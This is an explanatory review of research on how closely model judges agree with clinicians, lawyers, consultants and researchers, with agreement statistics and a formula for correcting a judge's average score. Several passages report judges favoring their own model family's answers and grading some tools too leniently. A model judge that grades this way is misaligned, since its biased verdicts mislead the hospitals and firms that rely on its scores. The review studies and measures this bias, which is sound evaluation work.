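An early test of a model judge against clinicians was discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their own field. There were 25 questions per field, and the answers came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians on 68% of comparisons and with the psychologists on 64%, while the dietitians agreed with one another on 75% and the psychologists on 72%. Agreement of 68% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

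GPT-4 reached those figures with a prompt that told it to act as an expert. Without that instruction, it agreed with the dietitians on 64% of comparisons and with the psychologists on 60%. One question out of 25 is worth four percentage points, and all the judge's overall figures are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers compared it with a single verdict per question from each panel. If so, the instruction led the judge to agree with each panel on only one more question.

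The researchers also recruited ten lay people per field, and GPT-4 (without the expert instruction) agreed with them on 80% of comparisons in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers tune models mostly on lay users' preferences. The written reasons fit this explanation. The experts objected to answers that were outdated or dangerous, and one psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat detail as clarity, whereas the experts thought too much detail could overwhelm a patient. But the gap between lay people and experts may again be only four or five questions per field, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

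Later studies have used newer judges, and most have also given the judge more than an instruction to pick the better answer.

### Results close to expert agreement

VERA-MH is an open-source safety test for chatbots that people may turn to when they are suicidal. One model plays a user in distress, the chatbot under test replies, and another model, the judge, grades the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge with six mental health clinicians on 90 of these conversations. Three clinicians reviewed each conversation and rated the chatbot on five points, including whether it noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. The clinicians and the judge, GPT-4o, used the same 30 items to assess these points. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement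 between the judge and their majority verdict was 0.81. Bentley and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by treating the judge as one more rater beside the clinicians. Agreement was then 0.76, practically the same as among the clinicians alone.

These clinicians had trained on the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so they probably agreed more than clinicians would without that preparation. They also worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employed most of the researchers, so an outside panel might interpret the rubric differently.

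Judges with high overall agreement can still miss serious potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues tested four judges. Of the 106 ratings in which a majority of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, GPT-5.2 caught 90 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 82. Sonnet had the highest overall agreement coefficient, though, at 0.82, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.2. The differences between the judges are within the margin of error, but a developer who chose by overall agreement would have picked the judge that missed the largest number of dangerous replies.

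The Mayo Clinic judge, with its kappa of 0.852, had even more help than the VERA-MH judge, because the researchers had refined its prompt on 132 practice questions before testing it on real patients' exchanges. Collaco and colleagues looked at why the judge had rejected 50 answers that the physicians accepted. It rejected half of them as relevant but incomplete or not specific enough, for example about timing, and ten because it judged AIVA's emergency warning generic or overcautious. The physicians' rules counted needless emergency referrals as incorrect, so the judge may sometimes have applied the rules more strictly than the physicians did.

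The best-known result for summaries of patient records is still the intraclass correlation of 0.818 (plausible range 0.772 to 0.854) between UW Health's judge and its physicians on the PDSQI-9 rubric. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Authority*, a review of medical judges, that the median difference between the judge's scores and the experts' was zero. Other teams have had weaker results with summaries. The German audit of clinical documents found large errors despite respectable coefficients. Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies cites work by Vasilev and colleagues in which judges were poor at spotting repetition, incoherence and invented facts. On some qualities, those judges tracked the experts less closely than BERTScore, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

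OpenAI's HealthBench has probably done the most to make model judges respectable in medicine. It involved 262 physicians, and it uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers against criteria that physicians wrote for each case, such as whether an answer names a medication and its dose. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched the physicians on all 34 criteria OpenAI used to test it as a grader.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the underlying figures as macro F1 scores, which weight "met" and "not met" verdicts equally so that a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common one. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 0.572 to 0.706, and the physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.569 to 0.730. GPT-4.1 did about as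 well as a physician, but at the lower end of the range, a physician's verdict predicted a colleague's only slightly better than guessing would.

### Results that fall short or depend on the comparison

In the medical benchmark MedHELM, a jury of models scored answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' scores, slightly higher than the 0.43 between clinicians. This is good evidence that the jury could replace one of these clinicians. But a correlation of 0.43 means that less than half of the variation in the clinicians' scores reflects real differences between the answers, so there is little reason to trust a single answer's score from the jury or a clinician.

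In the Rwandan study, clinicians agreed with one another only modestly, and the judges fell short of even that level. The clinicians were probably the same six senior doctors, each with at least three years of clinical experience, who rated answers for the parent study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Each clinician rating cost about $9.17, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive judge. For each of the eleven criteria, Williams and colleagues tested whether a judge's expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 4.1 passed on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on none.

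Even a judge that passes this test may disagree with the clinicians about every answer, because the test compares average scores. Scores that are too harsh on half the answers can offset scores that are too lenient on the rest. The kappa of 0.22 between judges and clinicians suggests that a good deal of this offsetting happened.

GPT-5 was also harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight, so the same medical assistant could look mediocre or excellent depending on which model graded it. Combining all five judges into a jury with equal weights did not cancel out these differences, and the jury matched the clinicians on only one criterion. When Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the clinicians' ratings as closely as possible, the best jury matched on five criteria, one more than Claude alone.

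No judge or jury matched the clinicians on demographic bias, the blind spot described earlier. The failure did not extend to a related criterion, whether the answer showed an understanding of the local context. This suggests that the problem was not a lack of knowledge about Rwanda. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge can look for references to local clinics or available drugs in a single answer, whereas demographic bias may only show when that answer is compared with what a different patient would have been told.

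The gap between the judges' expected scores and the clinicians' also varied with language. When the judges graded answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English, it widened by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, but narrowed by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. A hospital that works in a less common language would need to check its judge in that language, since an English result could overstate or understate how closely the judge matches clinicians.

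Some of the disagreement may come from the clinicians. They rated answers by other clinicians much higher than answers by models, and this preference was stronger than any judge's preference for its own model family. They may have been biased, or they may have noticed real strengths that the judges missed. The judges also had a simple prompt, without Rwandan guidelines or worked examples, and Williams and colleagues think a fuller prompt might narrow the gap. Their result therefore shows how poorly judges can do with only a general rubric, but it is weaker evidence of how a judge prepared as carefully as Mayo's would do in Rwanda.

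The results of a German study are more mixed and depend heavily on the choice of yardstick. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five models wrote answers. Ten physicians, who could see the flashcard's own answer, marked the models' answers to a core set of 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Nine models then judged the same answers.

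The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.709, so the judge was slightly behind a typical physician, though the difference was within the margin of error. Pairs of physicians averaged only 0.612, but that figure measures agreement with one colleague rather than with a majority. The other eight judges ranged from 0.616 down to 0.327, and the weakest was a small model that can run on a laptop.

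A judge that agrees well with clinicians overall can still distort a comparison between tools. Five of the nine judges had also written some of the answers. Four of these passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, a small Qwen model, passed its own about four points less often. A hospital choosing between two tools a few points apart could easily pick the wrong one if it relied on one of the four lenient judges.

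### How often researchers check

The studies above are among the better ones because they compared the judge with clinicians in some detail. The review by Li and colleagues that introduced the MedJUDGE framework covers 49 health care studies published between 2023 and early 2026. Thirteen of them used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias, and none tested whether its verdicts stayed stable over time. Twenty-seven used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family.

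The larger review of 134 studies, by a different Li and colleagues, collects the results of studies that did make the comparison.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians look encouraging, but they come from at most 36 of the 134 studies in the review, and fewer if any study appears in the table more than once. Researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish, or may have changed the prompt until the judge did better. The literature is also growing quickly. The review includes 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

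Several results in the review also depend on how researchers defined agreement. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The higher figure alone would overstate the judge's reliability, because matching at least one expert gets easier the more the experts disagree. In another study, a judge and the experts agreed on 80% of items, but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59 because one category was much more common than the others.

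In both reviews, agreement is higher on narrow tasks. In the smaller review, it ranges from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges combine different coefficients, so the exact numbers mean little, but agreement probably is higher for documentation. The physicians also disagree with each other on complex reasoning, which limits how closely a judge can match them.

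### What a judge can settle from the text

A model's agreement with human reviewers can vary widely even between tasks of the same kind. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment by Brake and Schaaf, who had Llama-2-70B, an old and weak model by current standards, look for contradictions in 40 computer-written medical notes. The model agreed perfectly with human reviewers on whether a note contradicted itself about the patient's gender (a kappa of 1.00) and well on age (0.79), but poorly on body parts (0.32). Gender and age usually appear as a word or a number. To spot a contradiction about the body, a reader has to know that pain in the calf and pain in the lower leg may be the same complaint, while pain in the left knee and pain in the right knee are not.

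Breaking a text into checkable claims makes the task easier. VeriFact, a system that Genovese and colleagues also describe, compares an account of a patient's hospital stay with the patient's records, one statement at a time. Three clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 of these statements. They agreed with one another on 67% to 89% of them, depending on who had written the text and how it was divided. VeriFact's best version agreed with their final labels on 93% of whole sentences and 89% of smaller claims. The judge had access to the relevant records, so it could check each claim against them instead of relying on what it had learned about medicine in training.

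In an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues, also taken from the review by Genovese and colleagues, models agreed less with experts when the criterion was vaguer. Five open-weight models and three experts rated 1,080 answers to patients' questions on eight criteria. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six of the criteria, counting the experts' median label as correct.

| Criterion | Judges' average accuracy |
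|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The top figures are probably high partly because bad answers were rare, which raises any judge's score. Diekmann and colleagues also wrote 35 plausible answers that deliberately contradicted the consensus, and the judges caught almost all of them. This is better evidence of skill than the 97.6%, although deliberate errors may be easier to find than those a good medical model makes.

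Empathy is at the bottom of that table, but a study of questions about eye disease suggests that models can judge feelings. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, collected questions posted under ophthalmology videos on YouTube and had four models answer them. Two judges graded each answer, with a third to break ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) independently graded 640 of the answers using the same criteria. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pairing.

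| Criterion | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

In the study by Bulla and colleagues, the judges did as well on empathy as on accuracy, and on both they agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other. This is probably because of how the study defined empathy. Only answers that explicitly acknowledged the person's feelings got the top score, while neutral and respectful answers got the middle score and dismissive or hostile ones got the lowest. A reader can point to the sentence that earns the top score, but the definition doesn't cover whether that sentence would comfort a frightened patient. Defining a criterion narrowly can therefore raise agreement by measuring something easier than what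 the hospital wanted to know.

Two other conditions favored the accuracy figures, and a hospital might not be able to reproduce them. The ophthalmologist who graded the answers had also written the reference answers for the judges, which may explain why the judges agreed more with the ophthalmologist than with the resident. The researchers also picked extra answers that the judges considered wrong, so that the sample had about as many inaccurate answers as accurate ones. In the full set, the best models were accurate more than 98% of the time, so errors would be rare and kappa would probably be lower.

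The judges' results on completeness are harder to explain. Bulla and colleagues defined it explicitly too, by whether the answer addressed all, some or none of the medical questions in the person's message. Yet the judges agreed with the two doctors noticeably less than the doctors agreed with each other. Perhaps the judges had trouble deciding what counted as a separate question in a rambling YouTube comment, or how fully a reply had to address each one. An explicit definition seems to help only if applying it takes little judgment.

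In the Rwandan results, model judges scored omissions of important information more accurately than irrelevant content, which all except GPT-5 treated too leniently. Some judges also strongly favored long answers. For each standard step up in length, Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating more than tripled, while the clinicians' rose by only a fifth. GPT-5's also rose by a fifth, so not every model judge has this strong preference. Williams and colleagues point out that a benchmark with a single score for completeness would miss this difference, because padding an answer doesn't make it less complete.

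Better instructions can bring model judges closer to human raters, even on criteria that seem subjective. In a study that Genovese and colleagues summarize, models rated the relationship between counselor and client in 859 online therapy sessions. Detailed scoring guidelines, describing the behavior each score should reflect, raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24% compared with minimal instructions. On whether counselor and client liked each other, GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%. In a project on medical question answering, a GPT-4o judge was off by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding examples that experts had marked reduced this to 0.94, and adding scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. The final figure is probably too optimistic, because the project had only 94 sets of questions and answers, with one reviewer for each comparison, and the researchers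 improved the prompt as they went along.

HealthBench takes this approach furthest, since its physicians decided in advance what a good answer to each case should contain. In the Rwandan study, one broad criterion covered agreement with medical consensus for every case, and the judge had to work out what the consensus required. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 34 matches out of 34 and 4 out of 11, though the two studies also used different judges, scales and tests of equivalence. HealthBench therefore moves the hardest part of the evaluation from the judge to the physicians who write the criteria. A hospital that wants the same result on its own questions has to pay for that work, and it can't write criteria for questions that patients haven't asked yet.

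Harm is hard to judge from text alone. Whether a reply about chest pain is dangerous depends on who reads it, what they already know and whether they call an ambulance anyway. Clinicians find this hard too. In the VERA-MH study, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was that one considered the chatbot's behavior best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm, accounting for 63 of their 229 disagreements. The judge's agreement with the clinicians was higher when the simulated user was in imminent danger and spoke openly about it than when the risk was lower or less openly expressed, although those subgroups were small. A chatbot's worst failures may well come when a user only hints at suicide, and the judge may be less reliable in those cases.

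### Newer judges and newer tools

The 2024 study used GPT-4 as the judge, and much stronger models have appeared since. If weak models caused most of the disagreement, newer judges should agree with clinicians more often. The best test is to compare an older and a newer judge with the same experts on the same answers, and two of the studies allow this.

| Task | Older judge | Newer judge | Clinicians |
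|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-risk conversations (Krippendorff's alpha) | GPT-4o: 0.81 | GPT-5.2: 0.78 | 0.77 |
| German medical questions (Cohen's kappa) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.595 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.694 | 0.709 |
| German medical questions (Cohen's kappa) | GPT-5 Nano: 0.541 | GPT-5.4 Nano: 0.560 | 0.709 |

Only Gemini improved much, and that was on short factual questions, where a stronger model can do better by having learned more facts. On the suicide-risk conversations, GPT-4o already agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, so the newer model had little room to improve overall agreement. The newer model still caught slightly more of the dangerous behavior than the other judges. The margins of error overlap in all three rows, and Philipp and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have limited the newer ones.

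Other results with recent models are just as uneven. In the 134-study review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators when checking medical concepts in their original form (a kappa of 0.78) but poorly on concepts the researchers had altered (0.24). GPT-5.2 agreed with experts on 66% of items when judging how precisely a medical term matched a database entry, the lowest figure among the 13 studies that reported percent agreement. As described earlier, GPT-5.5 had a negative average correlation with the specialists who compared answers to clinicians' questions. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better, but a hospital can't infer that from their scores on medical examinations.

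Stronger judges are also not necessarily better at flagging uncertain cases. In the German study, the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed best with the physicians, never declined. The two smallest models abstained most, on about 4% and 6% of answers, but hardly more often when the questions were difficult. A hospital that wants judges like these to pass uncertain cases to a physician would need a signal of uncertainty other than abstention.

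Newer tools may be harder to grade. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians as a judge was 0.92 when the chatbot was also GPT-4o, and 0.71 when it was the more recent Gemini 3. GPT-4o's own replies may be easier for it to grade, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations. During practice, they had been less consistent about chatbots that gave longer, broader replies. With only 30 conversations per chatbot, the size of the drop is uncertain.

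## How closely model judges match experts in law, business and research

Much professional work outside medicine produces a document, such as a consultant's slide deck, a lawyer's memo or a scientist's research proposal. Experts take longer to grade these than a reply to a patient, so a model judge could save them more time. But competent people may do the same job well in different ways, so there may be no single correct version to compare the work with.

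*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own past work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work that a professional delivered. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

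A comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same choices. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a full point when two graders reached the same verdict, half a point when only one of them declared a tie, and nothing when they chose opposite sides. The automated grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, so the grader gets about 31% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the professionals only about 42%.

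Weak tools inflate these agreement figures. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a program that always chose the professional's work could have agreed with the experts on up to 87.5% of GPT-4o's tasks (less if there were many ties). Patwardhan and colleagues confirm that agreement was highest for the weakest models, both among experts and between experts and the grader. A company choosing between two strong tools can therefore expect less agreement of both kinds. The grader also agreed less with the professionals about work by OpenAI's capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favor their own answers.

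The grader also had no internet access, could run code only in Python, handled sounds other than speech poorly, and sometimes displayed documents in the wrong font. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons and left them out of the agreement figures. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

Even a grader that matched experts' win-or-loss verdicts perfectly would not show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals how serious the failures were. Most often, they judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Roughly 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the new rater thought GPT-5's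 work was better.

### Splitting a report into criteria

Professionals agree far more often when they answer a narrower question. ProfBench, a benchmark from the chip company Nvidia, has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting that each require a report of several pages. One asks for an investment memo on how an international fund raises money for vaccines on capital markets. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 professionals write the tasks and 15 to 60 criteria for each. To meet one criterion, the vaccine memo must state that a breach of the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

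Three models (OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1) wrote a report for each task. The professional who had written the criteria then marked each one as met or not met, for a total of 7,347 verdicts. Two more people with the same expertise repeated the marking for 1,127 of these. Agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The GDPval professionals were much further from perfect agreement, although they also assessed long pieces of professional work.

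The model judges received one criterion and the report, but not the original task, and answered yes or no. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models on half of the data. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 0.79, and GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses as its grader, had 0.76. If yes and no were about equally common, a macro F1 of 0.79 would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.58. So the judges fell well short of the professionals, even on criteria the professionals found almost unambiguous.

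Scores varied by field, with no sign that judges do well in the sciences and badly in business. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87 in physics and 0.83 in consulting, but 0.72 in finance and 0.70 in chemistry. Each field had about ten tasks, so a few awkward ones could explain part of the variation.

The kind of criterion mattered less than its name suggests, because even a "style" criterion can be objective. One in ProfBench requires the report to round all share prices to two decimal places. GPT-5 scored 0.65 on style with almost no reasoning before the verdict and 0.79 with a little, probably because it needed the extra steps to check every number in the report. More reasoning would be less likely to help with the layout and aesthetics that GDPval's professionals also weighed, because there is no list of items to check.

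Splitting a report into criteria helps in two ways. A professional has already decided what a good report must contain, so the judge only has to check for it. Each report also has about thirty criteria, so one wrong verdict has little effect on the total, especially when some of the judge's errors are too generous and others too harsh. Wang and colleagues chose OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the benchmark's judge. It gets roughly a fifth of its verdicts wrong, but its total scores for the three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of the professionals', which is accurate enough to rank tools. These figures may slightly overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose the judge, and how much reasoning it uses for each type of criterion, after seeing the results on the same data.

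Wang and colleagues also penalized judges for treating the three report-writing models unequally. GPT-4.1 did well on this test because it was too lenient with all three by about the same amount. The share of criteria it passed was around five percentage points higher than the professionals' share. Such uniform leniency matters only when a report has to reach a fixed mark.

The kappa of 0.912 shows that professionals agree on whether a report meets a given criterion, but they might not have written the same criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement during the project, so choosing and wording them took a good deal of debate. The vaccine memo can meet one "reasoning" criterion just by stating that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, without giving any argument. It also loses no points for a false claim that no criterion mentions.

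Even with written criteria, HealthBench's physicians agreed only modestly on whether an answer met them. Agreement was higher on ProfBench, probably because many of its criteria name a particular fact that a reader can search for in a report.

### Legal reasons and a single expert

GDPval includes legal work, but an average across 44 occupations doesn't show how its grader did on law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) describes a small test of model judges on a legal question. The researchers trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They used two automatic techniques to pick out the passages behind each prediction, and wanted to know whether a lawyer would accept those passages as reasons.

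One legal expert picked passages by hand from ten cases, for comparison with those selected by the two automatic techniques. A second expert read the resulting 30 sets of passages without the rest of the case and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Most of the automatic selections met neither criterion. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a Moscow flat, one technique selected fragments like "the city . 6 . on an".

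Three older open-weight models answered the same two questions, with and without examples of the second expert's verdicts. Their kappa with that expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Llama 3.1 got the highest score when it judged sufficiency without examples, but the plausible range for that 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Random verdicts would score about zero, and only two of the 18 combinations of model, prompt and question had a plausible range entirely above that. Examples raised Gemma 2's agreement with the expert on both questions and lowered Llama 3.1's on both.

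The study's title refers to experts rejecting the techniques' choices, not to disagreement among the experts. The team did measure agreement among its legal experts while preparing the guidelines, when they judged individual passages from five other cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. But the experts were answering a different question from the two given to the model judges, and the researchers later dropped it. There is no measure of how well a second lawyer would have matched the expert on the 30 sets, so some of the model judges' apparent errors may be points on which lawyers differ.

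The judges agreed more with each other than with the expert. When Gemma and Mixtral received examples with polished explanations, their kappa on sufficiency was 0.87 with each other but about 0.2 with the expert, so their agreement evidently did not come mainly from matching the expert's verdict.

A model judge and an expert can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The expert rejected the *Malayevy* fragments as random words that made no sense. Gemma also rejected them, but its explanation in one run was that they described a property dispute and eviction that did not interfere with private or family life. It had constructed a story from the fragments and applied the law to that story. With a more readable selection, doing the same could have led to a different verdict from the expert's.

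These models are far behind the current frontier, and Namazov and colleagues limit their conclusion to open-weight models. Still, the result is consistent with the other study of this court described earlier, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, in which model judges matched human annotators on whether something had occurred but not on the quality of the reasoning. A law firm might reasonably use a model judge to check that a memo addresses every claim, but these judges could not reliably assess whether the memo's reasons would persuade a court.

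### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are even harder to judge from the text, because their value depends on experiments that nobody has run. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

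Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues from the other discussion pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and it was even higher when the two scores were at least two points apart.

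Baig and colleagues built the final test from 92 such clear and confident preferences. To estimate how well a human would do, they compared each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person expressing it. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time, excluding ties. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the other models ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, anything between roughly 40% and 60% could be luck, so only Fable 5's result is distinguishable from guessing, and barely so.

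The models made some of their errors because they judged proposals on how well they answered the question that had prompted them, which the instructions told them not to focus on. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on this criterion. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, although on only 18 pairs. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which wouldn't help much with a new researcher or a new kind of proposal.

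Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions and used a model to sort the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
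| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A model should be good at careful reading and literature searches, which could settle perhaps a third of these disagreements. The two largest groups, together 44% of the disagreements, come from differing beliefs about future experiments and differing priorities. Even a perfect reading of the proposal might not show which researcher's priorities a judge should apply.

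A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A judge with access to the literature might do better still, though the researchers might also change their minds if they had an afternoon for each proposal.

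The way the proposals were made may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote them all and helped select the best over several rounds, which probably removed proposals with flaws that models can easily detect. The remaining differences would then be the ones models are worst at detecting. This might partly explain why GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts much more closely in *InsightPro*, the study of research ideas described earlier.

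### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many automated benchmarks, grades by hand when it tests whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in this first round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of Epoch's standards for human work.

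In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks were few and came from one organization, so the gap may not hold elsewhere, but it is large enough to show the risk of an employer choosing a model by benchmarks alone.

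Hong's results also give reason to doubt that a model could have done the grading. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with the same weaknesses would tend to pass an article that misses the main point, particularly if the judge had written it. Epoch's staff can recognize the main point because they know what their readers already understand and what would surprise them. New employees learn this over months of having their drafts corrected, and it would be hard to put it all into a prompt.

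### What an expert can write down

The judge's task differs across these studies, and so does the measure of agreement, so the figures below are only a rough comparison.

| Judge's task | Experts with one another | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a report meets one written criterion | Kappa 0.91 | Macro F1 up to 0.79, or a kappa of roughly 0.58 |
| Choose the better of two pieces of professional work | 71% | 66% |
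| Decide whether passages are sufficient to show a violation of human rights | Not measured on the same question | Kappa from −0.03 to 0.40 |
| Choose the better of two research proposals | 77%, on clear preferences | 41–60% |

Judges are most useful on the first task, where an expert has written down the standard and the evidence is in the report. They also have the most room to improve there, because when a judge disagrees with the expert on ProfBench's criteria, the judge has usually made a mistake. The GDPval grader is only five points behind the professionals, largely because the professionals agree so little with each other.

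Most professional work mixes questions that have a correct answer with questions on which experts can disagree. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool whether a client should sue a supplier over a late delivery. A model judge could check whether the tool's memo gives the correct filing deadline, quotes the contract's clause on delays and adds up the losses properly. But whether to sue may depend on how much the client needs that supplier next year, and two good lawyers could disagree about that. A single overall score would combine both kinds of question, so the memo could score well for its deadlines and sums while giving bad advice.

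Benchmarks probably understate how much of a job depends on context that isn't written down. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people, and the professionals rated 89% of its instructions as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model judge given only the short request would also have to work out that context.

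Written criteria also take experts a long time to produce. A ProfBench professional spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the criteria and grading three reports. GDPval's professionals needed an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Having an expert read a single memo is therefore much quicker than writing criteria for it. Criteria are worth writing when a firm will use the same task many times, for example to test every new version of its drafting tool.

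## When a small set of expert labels makes a judge's scores usable

A hospital or firm that can't pay experts to grade everything can usually pay for a few hundred expert labels. It can use these to measure the judge's errors and correct the tool's average score for them. The corrected average can be accurate even when many of the judge's individual verdicts are wrong. All the methods below treat the expert's label as the truth, which is a big assumption where experts disagree.

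### How a judge's errors distort an average

Let θ be the share of a tool's answers that are truly acceptable. The judge passes most of the acceptable answers and, by mistake, some of the unacceptable ones. Its raw score, the share of all answers that it passes, should therefore come out at

expected raw score = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The Mayo Clinic's judge had a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%, and the physicians accepted 72.2% of AIVA's answers. The formula gives 0.946 × 0.722 + 0.098 × 0.278, or about 71%, which matches the judge's acceptance rate.

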